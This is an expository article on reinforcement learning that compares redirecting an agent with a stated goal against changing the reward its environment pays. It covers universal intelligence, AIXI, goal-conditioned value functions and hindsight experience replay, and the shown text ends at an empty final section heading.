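# Retargeting an agent by giving it a goal versus changing the reward its environment delivers

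## Agents, goals, rewards and the cost of changing a goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn to act well from numerical feedback. The system is called the agent, everything it acts on is its environment, and the feedback is its reward. People who build agents often want to retarget one that has already learned a task, which means getting it to pursue a different objective. There are two broad ways to do this. They can state the new objective in a message, if the agent has an input for such messages, or they can change what the environment rewards and leave the agent to infer the change from the rewards it receives.

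### Basic vocabulary

At each step, an agent receives an observation from its environment and picks an action, and the environment changes in response. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far. Observations can leave out a lot about the environment. In a maze example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent may see only what is in front of it, and the same view of a door may fit many different places. A good policy then has to use memory as well as the latest view.

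Much of the theory sets that complication aside. A Markov decision process is a model in which the agent sees the full state of the environment, and in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. To write one down, a designer lists the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward is a number that arrives after each step. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, where each later reward picks up one more factor of γ:

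$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 shrinks to about 0.86 after fifteen such factors and to about 0.84 after seventeen, so discounting mildly favours the shorter route. The value of a situation is the return that the agent can expect from it. It comes in two versions:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

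V is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. Q is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, which need not be the one π selects, and then follows π. An agent with accurate Q values for the best policy does not need to plan, because it can take the action with the highest Q in each state.

An agent's stored values combine knowledge of how the environment behaves with knowledge of what it rewards. If only the rewards change, those values may now be badly wrong, although everything the agent has learned about which action leads where is still right. How much this hurts depends on the agent's design. Murphy distinguishes model-free methods, which learn values or a policy directly from experience, from model-based methods, which first learn how the environment behaves and what it rewards and then compute a policy from the two. When only the rewards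 change, a model-based agent can keep what it has learned about the environment's behavior, but it still has to learn the new rewards and recompute its policy.

### A courier robot in a building of 1,024 rooms

In a hypothetical building with 1,024 rooms, a courier robot sets out from a loading bay. The robot comes in two versions, which have the same wheels, cameras and complete map. Both can drive to any room without mistakes. They differ only in how they receive their destination.

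The first robot has a keypad. When the dispatcher types 803, the robot drives to room 803. The number is a goal input, a message that specifies the objective. The robot's policy takes it as an argument alongside its observations. A policy that does this and acts differently for different goals is called a goal-conditioned policy.

The second robot has no keypad. The building sends it a reward of 1 when it enters the right room and 0 when it enters any other. Its designers have built in the knowledge that exactly one room is right at a time and that every room is equally likely to be the right one. The robot has to try rooms to learn where to deliver.

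Now the dispatcher wants deliveries to go to room 212. To redirect the first robot, the dispatcher types three digits. To redirect the second, the dispatcher has to change the rule by which the building gives rewards, and the robot gets no notice of the change. It drives to 803 as before, receives a reward of 0, and has to start searching. Once it has found room 212, it can go straight there on every later trip, and someone who watched only those later trips could not tell the two robots apart.

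The example deliberately simplifies the task by giving both robots a map. Without it, each would also have to learn its way around. The second robot's task is still hard in one respect, because a reward of 0 gives no hint of direction. Murphy describes this as sparse reward, where the reward is zero for almost all states and actions. The search would be much shorter if the reward increased slightly as the robot got closer to its destination.

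### Goal, reward function and reward signal

The goal, the reward function and the reward signal are different things, though people often use "goal" and "reward" interchangeably. The goal is what the dispatcher wants, such as getting a parcel to the accountant who ordered it. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each state or event, here 1 for entering room 212 and 0 for entering any other room. The reward signal is the sequence of numbers the robot receives as it drives, perhaps 0, 0, 0, 1. If the accountant moves to another office, the rule no longer encodes the goal, though the robot still receives the rewards the rule prescribes. If the sensor on the door of room 212 breaks, the robot receives the wrong rewards even though the rule still encodes the goal.

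Formal work on designing agents often starts by distinguishing the designer's goal from the rule that rewards the agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the designer's real preferences between outcomes with a reward function, r*. The agent is given a proxy, r̂, which only approximates r* because real preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, likewise separate the designer, who has the purpose in mind, from the agent, which receives a learning signal that reflects it. In their setting, the designer may also observe more than the agent does, as when the dispatcher knows that the accountant has moved but the robot sees only doors.

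Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow a distinction from linguistics to describe the same relation. Reward is the written form of a goal, and its meaning is a preference between ways of behaving. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. In the building, a reward of 10 for the right room would express the same preference as a reward of 1. Forms with the same meaning can still differ in how easy they are to work with. Their example is eating out less, which is roughly the same goal as cooking at home more. The second is probably easier to plan from, because a person can begin with a single dish without thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. The difficulty of changing to a new goal therefore depends partly on how someone writes it.

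Some goals cannot be expressed by a Markov reward function, the standard kind, which depends only on the most recent state and action. Abel and Ho restate a theorem from earlier work by Abel and others: in any finite environment of the type they consider, one can divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones so that no Markov reward function ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. For example, suppose the courier passes two junctions on every trip and reaches the second whichever way it turns at the first. The dispatcher will accept a robot that turns left at both or right at both, but not one that mixes. Write the rewards for turning left and right as a_L and a_R at the first junction, and as b_L and b_R at the second. The two acceptable policies earn a_L + b_L and a_R + b_R, and the two unacceptable ones earn a_L + b_R and a_R + b_L. Both pairs add up to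 the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones, even if the second reward is discounted.

The dispatcher could state that goal in one sentence. A reward rule could express it too if it had some memory of the first turn. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses rules of this kind. A reward machine tracks what has happened so far and, after every step, outputs the reward function that applies next. According to Abel and Ho's summary, Bowling and colleagues also found that a Markov reward is enough exactly when the designer's preferences satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth that governs how preferences behave over time.

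The literature is less consistent about the gap between the rule and the signal. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that some texts treat the two as identical, while others take the signal to be limited and perhaps distorted information about a true reward function. The difference matters a good deal for retargeting. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, the reward function is usually a black box to the agent, which can get the reward for its current situation but cannot see the structure the programmer used to define it. They suggest that an agent with access to the specification might learn faster. The second courier shows how large the difference can be, since the entire rule fits on one line and a robot that could read it would not need to search.

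The goal a trained agent pursues can also differ from its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, point out that reward changes an agent's network during training, but this does not ensure that the agent will aim at reward in situations unlike those it trained on. Changing the reward function may therefore fail to retarget the agent.

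### What a change of goal uses up

Turner and Tadepalli give a formal definition of a retargetable decision-maker. Take a procedure that chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B, and that has some adjustable parameter, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if one fixed rearrangement of the parameter turns every setting that favours A into a setting that favours B. Their contrasting case is a "stubborn" procedure that picks A whatever the parameter. The definition is about whether a redirection exists, and it leaves out the price. It even admits a procedure that ignores its parameter and picks at random, provided B has more outcomes in it than A, because such a procedure never favours A in the first place. They also apply the term to training processes, so that training a fresh policy on a new reward function counts. For an agent that already exists, the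 interesting quantity is the retargeting cost, meaning whatever the change of goal uses up. It has five components:

- Description bits: the length of the message that specifies the new objective.
- Trials: attempts in the environment. For the second courier, one trial is one entry into one room.
- Reward labels: individual judgements of how good an outcome was, whether a person or a program supplies them.
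- Computation: the planning and learning that turn the new objective into actions.
- Retraining: changes to the agent's stored parameters, where the old ones will not serve.

In the building, every trial produces a label, because every door the robot opens produces one number. Elsewhere, one can occur without the other. Scoring recordings of old trips against a new objective produces labels without new trials, while a robot that roams the corridors to learn the map, without receiving rewards, makes trials without labels. Retraining always uses computation and often trials, and it changes the agent, whereas working out a new route leaves the agent unchanged.

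A change of reward can take only a few words to describe and still be followed by a lot of training. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) studied nine changes to the rules of chess using AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In one variant, forcing stalemate wins the game instead of drawing it. The pieces move as before, so only the reward changes. Yet the researchers trained the program from scratch for this variant, as they did for every other, over a million training steps with 4,096 positions in each batch. AlphaZero's network estimates the likely result of a position and suggests moves to examine first. A network trained on ordinary chess would have learned to do both under the old scoring, in which some endgames that are now wins were draws. The experiment doesn't show that a million steps were necessary, because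 the researchers wanted comparable players for each variant and did not report trying to adapt the network they had already trained on ordinary chess.

People disagree about how much of an agent's skill survives a change of goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes finding the search process inside a trained AI system and pointing it directly at a chosen target. He thinks people already have a similar process, and lists jobs that one colleague had taken on, including prototyping an office and finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice. A commenter on the post replies that if the chess engine Stockfish were retargeted to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, it could keep its search but would lose the heuristics that make the search fast, because those only estimate the chance of winning. Its tables of solved endgames would probably need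 recomputing too. Wentworth answers a similar objection by saying that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide between any two points in a maze.

Both sides argue from examples that seem right. The courier's map is as useful for finding room 212 as room 803, but a memorised list of the best turn at each corner on the way to room 803 is nearly useless for most other rooms. How much computation and retraining an agent needs for a new goal depends largely on whether it has stored something like the map or the list, and its performance on the old goal may not show which.

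Preparing an agent to accept different goals also takes effort. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) survey agents that build up reusable skills, such as opening doors, and warn that discovering those skills can take more experience and computation than solving a single task directly. The extra effort is worthwhile only if the agent uses the skills often enough. The same is true of the keypad robot, because somebody had to build or train a policy that responds correctly to all 1,024 numbers. That work is separate from the effort of changing the destination, but if the destination changes only once in the robot's life, the work may well exceed the effort the keypad saves.

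### Between telling and paying

The two couriers are the ends of a range, and many systems lie between them. In a common design, developers train an agent by reward and then direct it with a stated goal. Murphy describes the basic version, a goal-conditioned Markov decision process, in which the reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal state g and 0 otherwise, and the policy takes both g and the current state as inputs. The agent learns from rewards that depend on the stated goal, and after training the goal input alone can direct it. The keypad robot could easily have learned its task this way.

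Klissarov and colleagues define a goal as a vector that the policy can take as input, a reward function for that goal, and a continuation function that sets the timescale for achieving it. The definition includes both what the agent is told and how it is rewarded. Goals in plain language fit the same pattern. Murphy describes a project that trains an agent in the video game Minecraft on instructions such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool". No single frame shows whether the agent has done this, so during training a separate model that learned from a large collection of videos paired with text compares the last several frames with the instruction and produces a reward.

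Because there are so many designs in between, it would be useful to have one measure of general ability that also showed how easily an agent can take up a new goal. The best-known candidate is universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. It adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Whether two agents with the same score can differ greatly in how hard they are to redirect depends largely on what the score counts. A test that counted only deliveries after the search was over would give the two couriers equal scores, while a test that counted reward from the first trip onwards would lower the second robot's score for every wrong door.

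## How universal intelligence places the goal inside the environment

In the universal intelligence measure, every agent is in the second courier's position and can learn what it should do only from the rewards it receives. Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence* why they set the measure up this way, starting with how an agent could know its goal at all.

### Three ways to know a goal

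Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition they drew from psychologists' accounts of human intelligence. They concede that an agent with no goal might still be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. The agent therefore needs a goal and some way of knowing what that goal is.

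Legg and Hutter reject building the goal into the agent, because that limits each agent to a single goal and they want agents that can be informed of a new one. They also reject explaining the goal in language. This works easily for people, but a measure for agents of every kind cannot assume that they all understand language. Legg and Hutter remark that direct explanation is not very effective even with an animal as intelligent as a dog or a cat. Their objection is to requiring language of every agent, so it does not count against giving written goals to agents that can read them, as today's language models can. But a measure that required reading could not rank the simple learning algorithms that they also wanted to compare.

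Their own solution is an extra channel that gives the agent a single number, the reward, indicating how good its current situation is. They call this, in some sense, a blend of the other two options. Every agent has the same built-in goal in the narrow sense, which is to receive as much reward as possible. The goal in the broad sense is flexible, because one environment might reward winning a game and another solving a puzzle. They compare this with training an animal. The animal's narrow goal may always be to get more treats, but to get them it may have to learn whatever trick its trainer chooses.

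Legg and Hutter mention a drawback of this method when they discuss tests of animal intelligence. A tester who cannot explain the problem to an animal has to guide it with food. The result then reflects both how well the animal solves the task and how quickly it learns what the task is. Legg and Hutter accept that such results need careful interpretation, but they adopt the method because they need its generality.

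### From rewards to a single score

In the formal version the environment goes first, and its observations o and rewards r alternate with the agent's actions a to form a history:

$$o_1 r_1 a_1\, o_2 r_2 a_2\, o_3 r_3 a_3 \dots$$

Legg and Hutter treat an agent as only its policy, π, where π(a₃ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that it takes action a₃ after that history. They describe an environment by µ, where µ(o_k r_k | o₁r₁a₁ … a_{k−1}) is the probability that it delivers a given observation and reward after the history so far. Both probabilities can depend on the entire history. A reward rule can therefore depend on which way the courier turned at an earlier junction, so the limits on Markov rewards do not apply.

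Next, Legg and Hutter need a measure of success. They compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer draws level only after 640 cycles. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. A discount factor would settle the matter, but it would also fix how far ahead an agent needs to plan, and for every such horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. So they require instead that the total reward from an environment never exceeds 1. The value of an agent in µ is then simply its expected total:

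$$V_\mu^\pi := \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Any preference for early reward over late reward is now part of the environment too, because it lies in the schedule of payments.

Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments consists of every environment that respects this bound and whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. They regard flexibility across environments as a defining feature of intelligence. They write that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless without significant human intervention.

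The set of environments, E, is infinite, so its members cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the series and gives 58, but hardly anyone would think 58 more likely.

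They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x, this is the length in bits of the shortest program p that outputs x on a fixed universal computer U, called the reference machine:

$$K(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself. An environment is complex in the same sense if specifying its probabilities takes a long program. A complex environment can still be very easy, for example if it has intricate dynamics but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

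Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(µ)). An environment that takes ten more bits to specify counts 1,024 times less. The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum of its values:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* also describes Υ(π) as the agent's expected reward in a single mixture of all the environments, with the same weights. This is like picking an environment at random, with simpler ones more likely, and putting the agent into it without telling it which one was picked.

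*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weighting formula. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. The change alters K by at most a constant that does not depend on the environment, but that constant can matter for weak agents. It can also matter for goals, because environments get more weight when their reward rules are short to write on the chosen machine.

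### The goal as part of µ

The symbol µ covers both how the environment behaves and what it pays for. Write h for the history up to and including the agent's latest action. By the ordinary rules of probability, any µ splits into two factors:

$$\mu(o_k r_k \mid h) = D(o_k \mid h)\cdot R(r_k \mid h, o_k)$$

D is the dynamics, which determine what the agent will observe, and R is the rule that assigns reward. Υ uses only their product, which changes if someone changes R and leaves D alone, so a new goal is formally a new environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, likewise describes an environment as a combination of dynamics and a reward function.

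Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game is small enough to show this in full. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land: 0, 1 or 2. A player who guesses right keeps both coins, a reward of $1, and otherwise gets nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads come up a quarter of the time each. If P(o) is the chance of o heads, the environment is:

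$$\mu(o_k r_k \mid \dots a_{k-1}) = \begin{cases} P(o_k) & \text{if } o_k = a_{k-1} \text{ and } r_k = 1\\ P(o_k) & \text{if } o_k \neq a_{k-1} \text{ and } r_k = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The formula in the original paper assigns the full probability of losing to each losing outcome, so its probabilities add up to more than 1. This version corrects that. The best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the time, while guessing either 0 or 2 wins a quarter of the time.

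Suppose the game rewards wrong guesses instead. The coins fall as before, and the player has the same observations and the same three guesses. In the formula, only the = and the ≠ change places. This gives a different µ with a different best policy, because guessing 0 or 2 now wins three quarters of the time, while guessing 1 still wins half the time. The two games are separate terms in the sum for Υ. Their weights are probably similar, since a small edit turns a program for one into a program for the other.

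A new environment does not always require new behaviour. If the game rewarded the agent for guessing the number of tails, it would again be a different µ, because a guess of 0 would now win when both coins came up heads. But always guessing 1 would still be the best policy.

The original game and the reversed one also show how an agent can raise its Υ score by working out its goal. To keep the total reward within 1, let a win in round k pay 2^(−k), a schedule that Legg and Hutter use in another example. Suppose a player is equally likely to face either game and isn't told which. Always guessing 1 earns 0.5 on average across the two games, and so does always guessing 0. But the coins and the payment in the first round together reveal the rule, since the original game pays only for a match and the reversed game only for a mismatch. A player who then follows the right policy averages 0.5625.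 A player who knew the rule from the start would average 0.625. Having to discover the goal therefore lowers the average by 0.0625, a small loss because one round is enough to discover it.

The rule could also switch from one version to the other in round 50. This is still a single environment, whose program contains both rules and the time of the switch. Strictly speaking, nobody changes an agent's goal in this framework. The agent either faces a different µ or was in an environment with a switch from the beginning.

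Legg and Hutter expected the objection that the real universe does not limit how much reward it gives. They reply that reward for a particular agent is an interpretation of the universe's state, not a property of the universe itself. In humans, that interpretation happens inside the body, as when a burn hurts. But an artificial agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum. A more accurate framework, they say, would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the environment's state. For their purposes, they consider it enough to "fold this goal mechanism into the environment". Even with a separate goal system, the agent would receive only the rewards and would never see the rule behind them.

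### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined before the measure existed. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from a ranking of agents that was built around AIXI's equations. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. Here the agent moves first in each cycle and lives for m cycles. The line is easier to follow in two steps. Write e_i for the observation and reward of cycle i taken together, and a_{1:m} for all the actions from cycle 1 to cycle m. The first step gives a weight W to every possible course of events:

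$$W(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The second step uses these weights to choose the action for cycle k:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} W(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m}) \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i$$

The terms work as follows:

- Each q is a program, and serves as a guess about the environment. When the universal computer U runs q on a sequence of actions, it produces a sequence of observations and rewards.
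- The condition under the sum in W keeps only the programs that reproduce everything AIXI has received so far, together with the possible future under consideration.
- The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) makes a program count for less the longer it is.
- The sum over i adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the end of AIXI's life.
- The sums over e average over what AIXI might receive next. The maximisations assume that it will choose the best action at each later step. They alternate with the sums because later choices can depend on what has arrived by then.
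- The arg max at the front selects the action that begins the best plan.

AIXI learns by dropping from its sum every program whose output disagrees with what has happened. In the Two Coins Game, a single reward for a wrong guess eliminates every program that outputs rewards only for correct guesses. Programs in the formula are deterministic, but a mixture of them can represent random events such as coin tosses.

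The formula contains rewards but no symbol for a goal. The programs generate the rewards along with the observations, so each q is a guess about both the dynamics and the goal. Genewein and colleagues say the reward signal gives AIXI partial information about its task. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. The fair comparison is therefore between AIXI and a language model's architecture and training method together, scored on the reward collected over the model's whole lifetime. One could also compare a trained model with AIXI after giving AIXI the same training data.

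AIXI has the highest average score, but it does not do best in every environment. Hutter (2003) proves in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no agent could, using a pair of environments he calls heaven and hell. The agent's first action is 0 or 1. In one environment, choosing 0 leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle forever, and choosing 1 leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Any first action is therefore catastrophic in one of the two environments. The agent can discover the mistake from its reward only after it is too late to correct it, though one bit of information in advance would have been enough to avoid it.

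Nobody can run AIXI, because no general procedure can compute its sum over programs exactly. A computation can only approach the answer in the limit. Hutter also defines a restricted version, AIXItl, which he shows to be at least as intelligent, by a related measure, as any agent limited to a program of l bits and t steps of computation per cycle. AIXItl's own computing time is on the order of t·2^l, and for programs of only 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30.

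### Versions that a computer can run

Υ itself has the same problem, because K is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test that samples environments instead. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight basic instructions, and ran each one as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the weighting happens automatically and the estimate is a plain average of the rewards:

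$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) := \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" introduces a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, in which each environment is a program. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's actions and writes a string of symbols. The first symbol is the reward and the next is the observation, so the same short program contains both the environment's dynamics and the agent's goal.

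One detail of AIQ comes close to retargeting. An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether the sign of every reward is reversed. To reduce random error, Legg and Veness ran each program once with the bit off and once with it on, which gave them pairs of environments with the same dynamics and opposite goals. But they ran the two as separate trials and combined the results, so the score does not measure how hard it would be for an agent trained on one to switch to the other.

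In trials of 100,000 cycles, AIQ ranked the agents as Legg and Veness expected. An agent that acted at random scored zero, increasingly sophisticated learners scored higher, and MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, scored highest. In shorter trials the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI, which has a complex world model and learns slowly, no longer ranked first. The time an agent needs to learn how its environment works, including what it rewards, therefore affects its score. Small changes to the reference machine made little difference, though Legg and Veness tested only one basic design.

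More recent work has mostly moved away from direct estimates of Υ. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) treats the measure as practically uncomputable and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks, each scored between 0 and 1. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) replaces K with a computable relative, Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. He uses language models as the reference machines and tested twelve of them on problems of measured complexity. Harder problems had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79. In each problem, the model continues a sequence. There are no actions or reward signals, and the goal is always the same, so the test provides no evidence about retargeting. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) similarly objected to an earlier test in this series because success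 in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

### What a single reward channel gains and leaves out

The main advantage is that every task uses the same interface. To set a new problem, a tester only has to write a new environment, and the agent needs no new input. Hutter's 2012 survey describes a single agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The design also doesn't depend on what is inside the agent, so the same definition covers a lookup table, a robot or a person pressing buttons.

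The measure has no separate term for a goal. E is a set of environments, and it does not identify the two coin games as the same game with different rewards. K(µ) is a single number for the whole environment, so it does not show how many of the bits describe the reward rule. Ben Goertzel later proposed a version of the measure that treats goals separately.

Someone can still send the agent a message about its goal, but the message has to arrive as an ordinary observation. AIXI can learn to use such messages, and Hutter notes that it will "listen" to an informative teacher because doing so helps it earn reward. But it first has to learn what the messages mean, which takes either experience or a prior that happens to favor the right interpretation. Suppose a sign at the start of the heaven and hell problem displayed the number of the right action. AIXI would see the sign before choosing, but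 some programs reward following the sign and others reward doing the opposite, and AIXI would not yet have the experience to rule out either kind. Its choice would depend on which kind had more weight in its prior. An agent with a goal input avoids this problem if its designers have already built or trained it to act on the message.

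## Agents that take a goal as an input

Most agents with a goal input learn to use it through goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises pursuing many goals in the same environment and always receives the current goal along with its observations.

### The goal as a triple

The definition by Klissarov and colleagues combines a goal vector, a goal reward and a continuation function in a triple, (g, r^g, γ_g). The vector g can be a room number or the coordinates of a target. The continuation function replaces the fixed discount factor, and its value can change from step to step. When it drops to 0, the task ends and later rewards don't count.

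When the goal is a state to reach, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, pay the usual reward of 1 on arrival and end the task there. With s' for the next state:

$$R_g(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = g\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \gamma_g(s') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s' = g\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy and the value functions each gain one argument. The policy becomes π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The action values become:

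$$Q(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_g(s,a,s') + \gamma_g(s')\,V(s',g)\right]$$

If the courier robot is d moves from room 212 and takes the shortest route, its value for the goal 212 is γ^(d−1). With γ = 0.99, the value is 1 from one move away and about 0.98 from three moves away. The same positions have different values for the goal 803. To pursue either goal g from state s, the robot takes the action a with the highest Q(s, a, g).

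### What happens when the goal changes

Suppose the dispatcher types 212 while the robot is halfway to room 803. At the next step, the robot switches from choosing its actions from π(a | s, 803) to choosing them from π(a | s, 212). Only the goal vector changes, while the policy's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay the same. The robot needs no trials or rewards to make the switch, and it does no more computation than it would have done to reach 803.

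Some training regimes include switches of this kind. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) train agents in Craftax, a game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools in a randomly generated world. When an agent achieves its goal, it receives another and continues from where it is, so it practises starting a new goal partway through an episode. An agent that received goals only at the start of episodes in training might do worse after a switch, because it could be in a situation from which it had never started a goal.

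The agent doesn't need a reward when its goal is switched, but it does need one during training, when something has to check whether it has achieved the goal it was given. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) computes the reward from a test f_g(s), which returns 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 if it does not. Without such a check, nothing would connect the number 212 with room 212. Even with one, the agent may learn a meaning for the message that fits its training but not what its designers intended.

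### From separate learners to one network

The idea of learning about many goals at once goes back to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993. According to Matthews and colleagues, Kaelbling's agent kept a separate table of values for each goal and updated every table after each step. In 2011, Richard Sutton and colleagues extended this to larger problems with a system called Horde. Horde consists of many small learners, called demons, which all learn from the same stream of experience. In the version relevant here, each demon learns the values for one goal.

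Horde depends on off-policy learning, which means learning about one way of behaving while following another. A robot on its way to room 803 may pass room 212, and the demon for room 212 can learn from that even though the robot was not trying to get there. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, the time and memory that Horde needs per step stay constant as it runs. But Schaul and colleagues point out that separate learners cannot exploit what their goals have in common unless they share parameters. Without shared parameters, the demon for room 212 cannot use what the demon for room 211 next door has learned.

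"Universal Value Function Approximators" replaces the separate learners with a single function, called a UVFA and written V(s, g; θ), where s is the state, g is the goal and θ stands for the function's weights. In the paper's preferred design, one network turns the state into a short vector, another does the same for the goal, and a simple operation such as a dot product combines the two into a value. Training has two stages. The first arranges known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and finds short row and column vectors whose products approximately reproduce the table. The second trains the two networks to output those vectors. In the paper's tests, this was about ten times faster than training the whole function directly.

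Schaul and colleagues tested UVFAs mainly in small grid worlds. In one test, they trained a UVFA with a random half of the states as goals, and it gave useful values for goals in the other half. They also tried the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat the pellet at a given position. They trained 150 demons and built a UVFA from only 29 of them. For five pellets whose demons were not among the 29, the UVFA's values resembled those the demons had learned, though the comparison was by eye.

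### Learning from failed attempts

Sparse reward is still a problem for a goal-conditioned agent, because the agent rarely achieves its given goal early in training. Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this with hindsight experience replay (HER), which stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal the agent did achieve.

They illustrate the problem with a puzzle in which the state is a row of bits and each action flips one of them. The agent receives −1 after every action that leaves it short of the target and 0 when it gets there. Suppose a four-bit puzzle starts at 0000 with the target 1011, and the agent makes these moves:

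| Step | State before | Bit flipped | State after | Reward for goal 1011 | Reward for goal 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | second | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0100 | fourth | 0101 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0101 | first | 1101 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1101 | third | 1111 | −1 | 0 |

The attempt fails to reach the original goal, and its rewards are the same for good and bad flips. HER then replaces the goal with 1111, the state the agent ended in, and recomputes the rewards, so the last action now succeeds. The learning algorithm can set Q(1101, flip third, 1111) to 0 and work backwards, giving the third step a value of −1, the second −1 − γ, and the first −1 − γ − γ². The agent has learned a route to 1111 from an attempt to reach 1011. Because one network covers all goals, this may also help with goals that resemble 1111.

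The substitution is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do. Flipping the third bit of 1101 gives 1111 whatever the agent's goal. HER must also be able to compute the reward for a goal other than the current one. An agent that receives only a reward signal cannot do this, because the signal gives the reward for its actions only under the current rule.

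A standard learning algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, or about 8,000 states. With HER it solved it up to 50 bits, or about 10^15 states. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The goal was a position for the object, and the reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to it. Their algorithm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with HER and none without it. The best version of HER replayed each step with several goals, each a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt.

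They also moved the pick-up policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with small random errors in its observations, it succeeded in all five. They found that the arm learned faster when it practised with many target positions, even when they cared about only one, so in that case the ability to take other goals required no extra training time.

### Current methods

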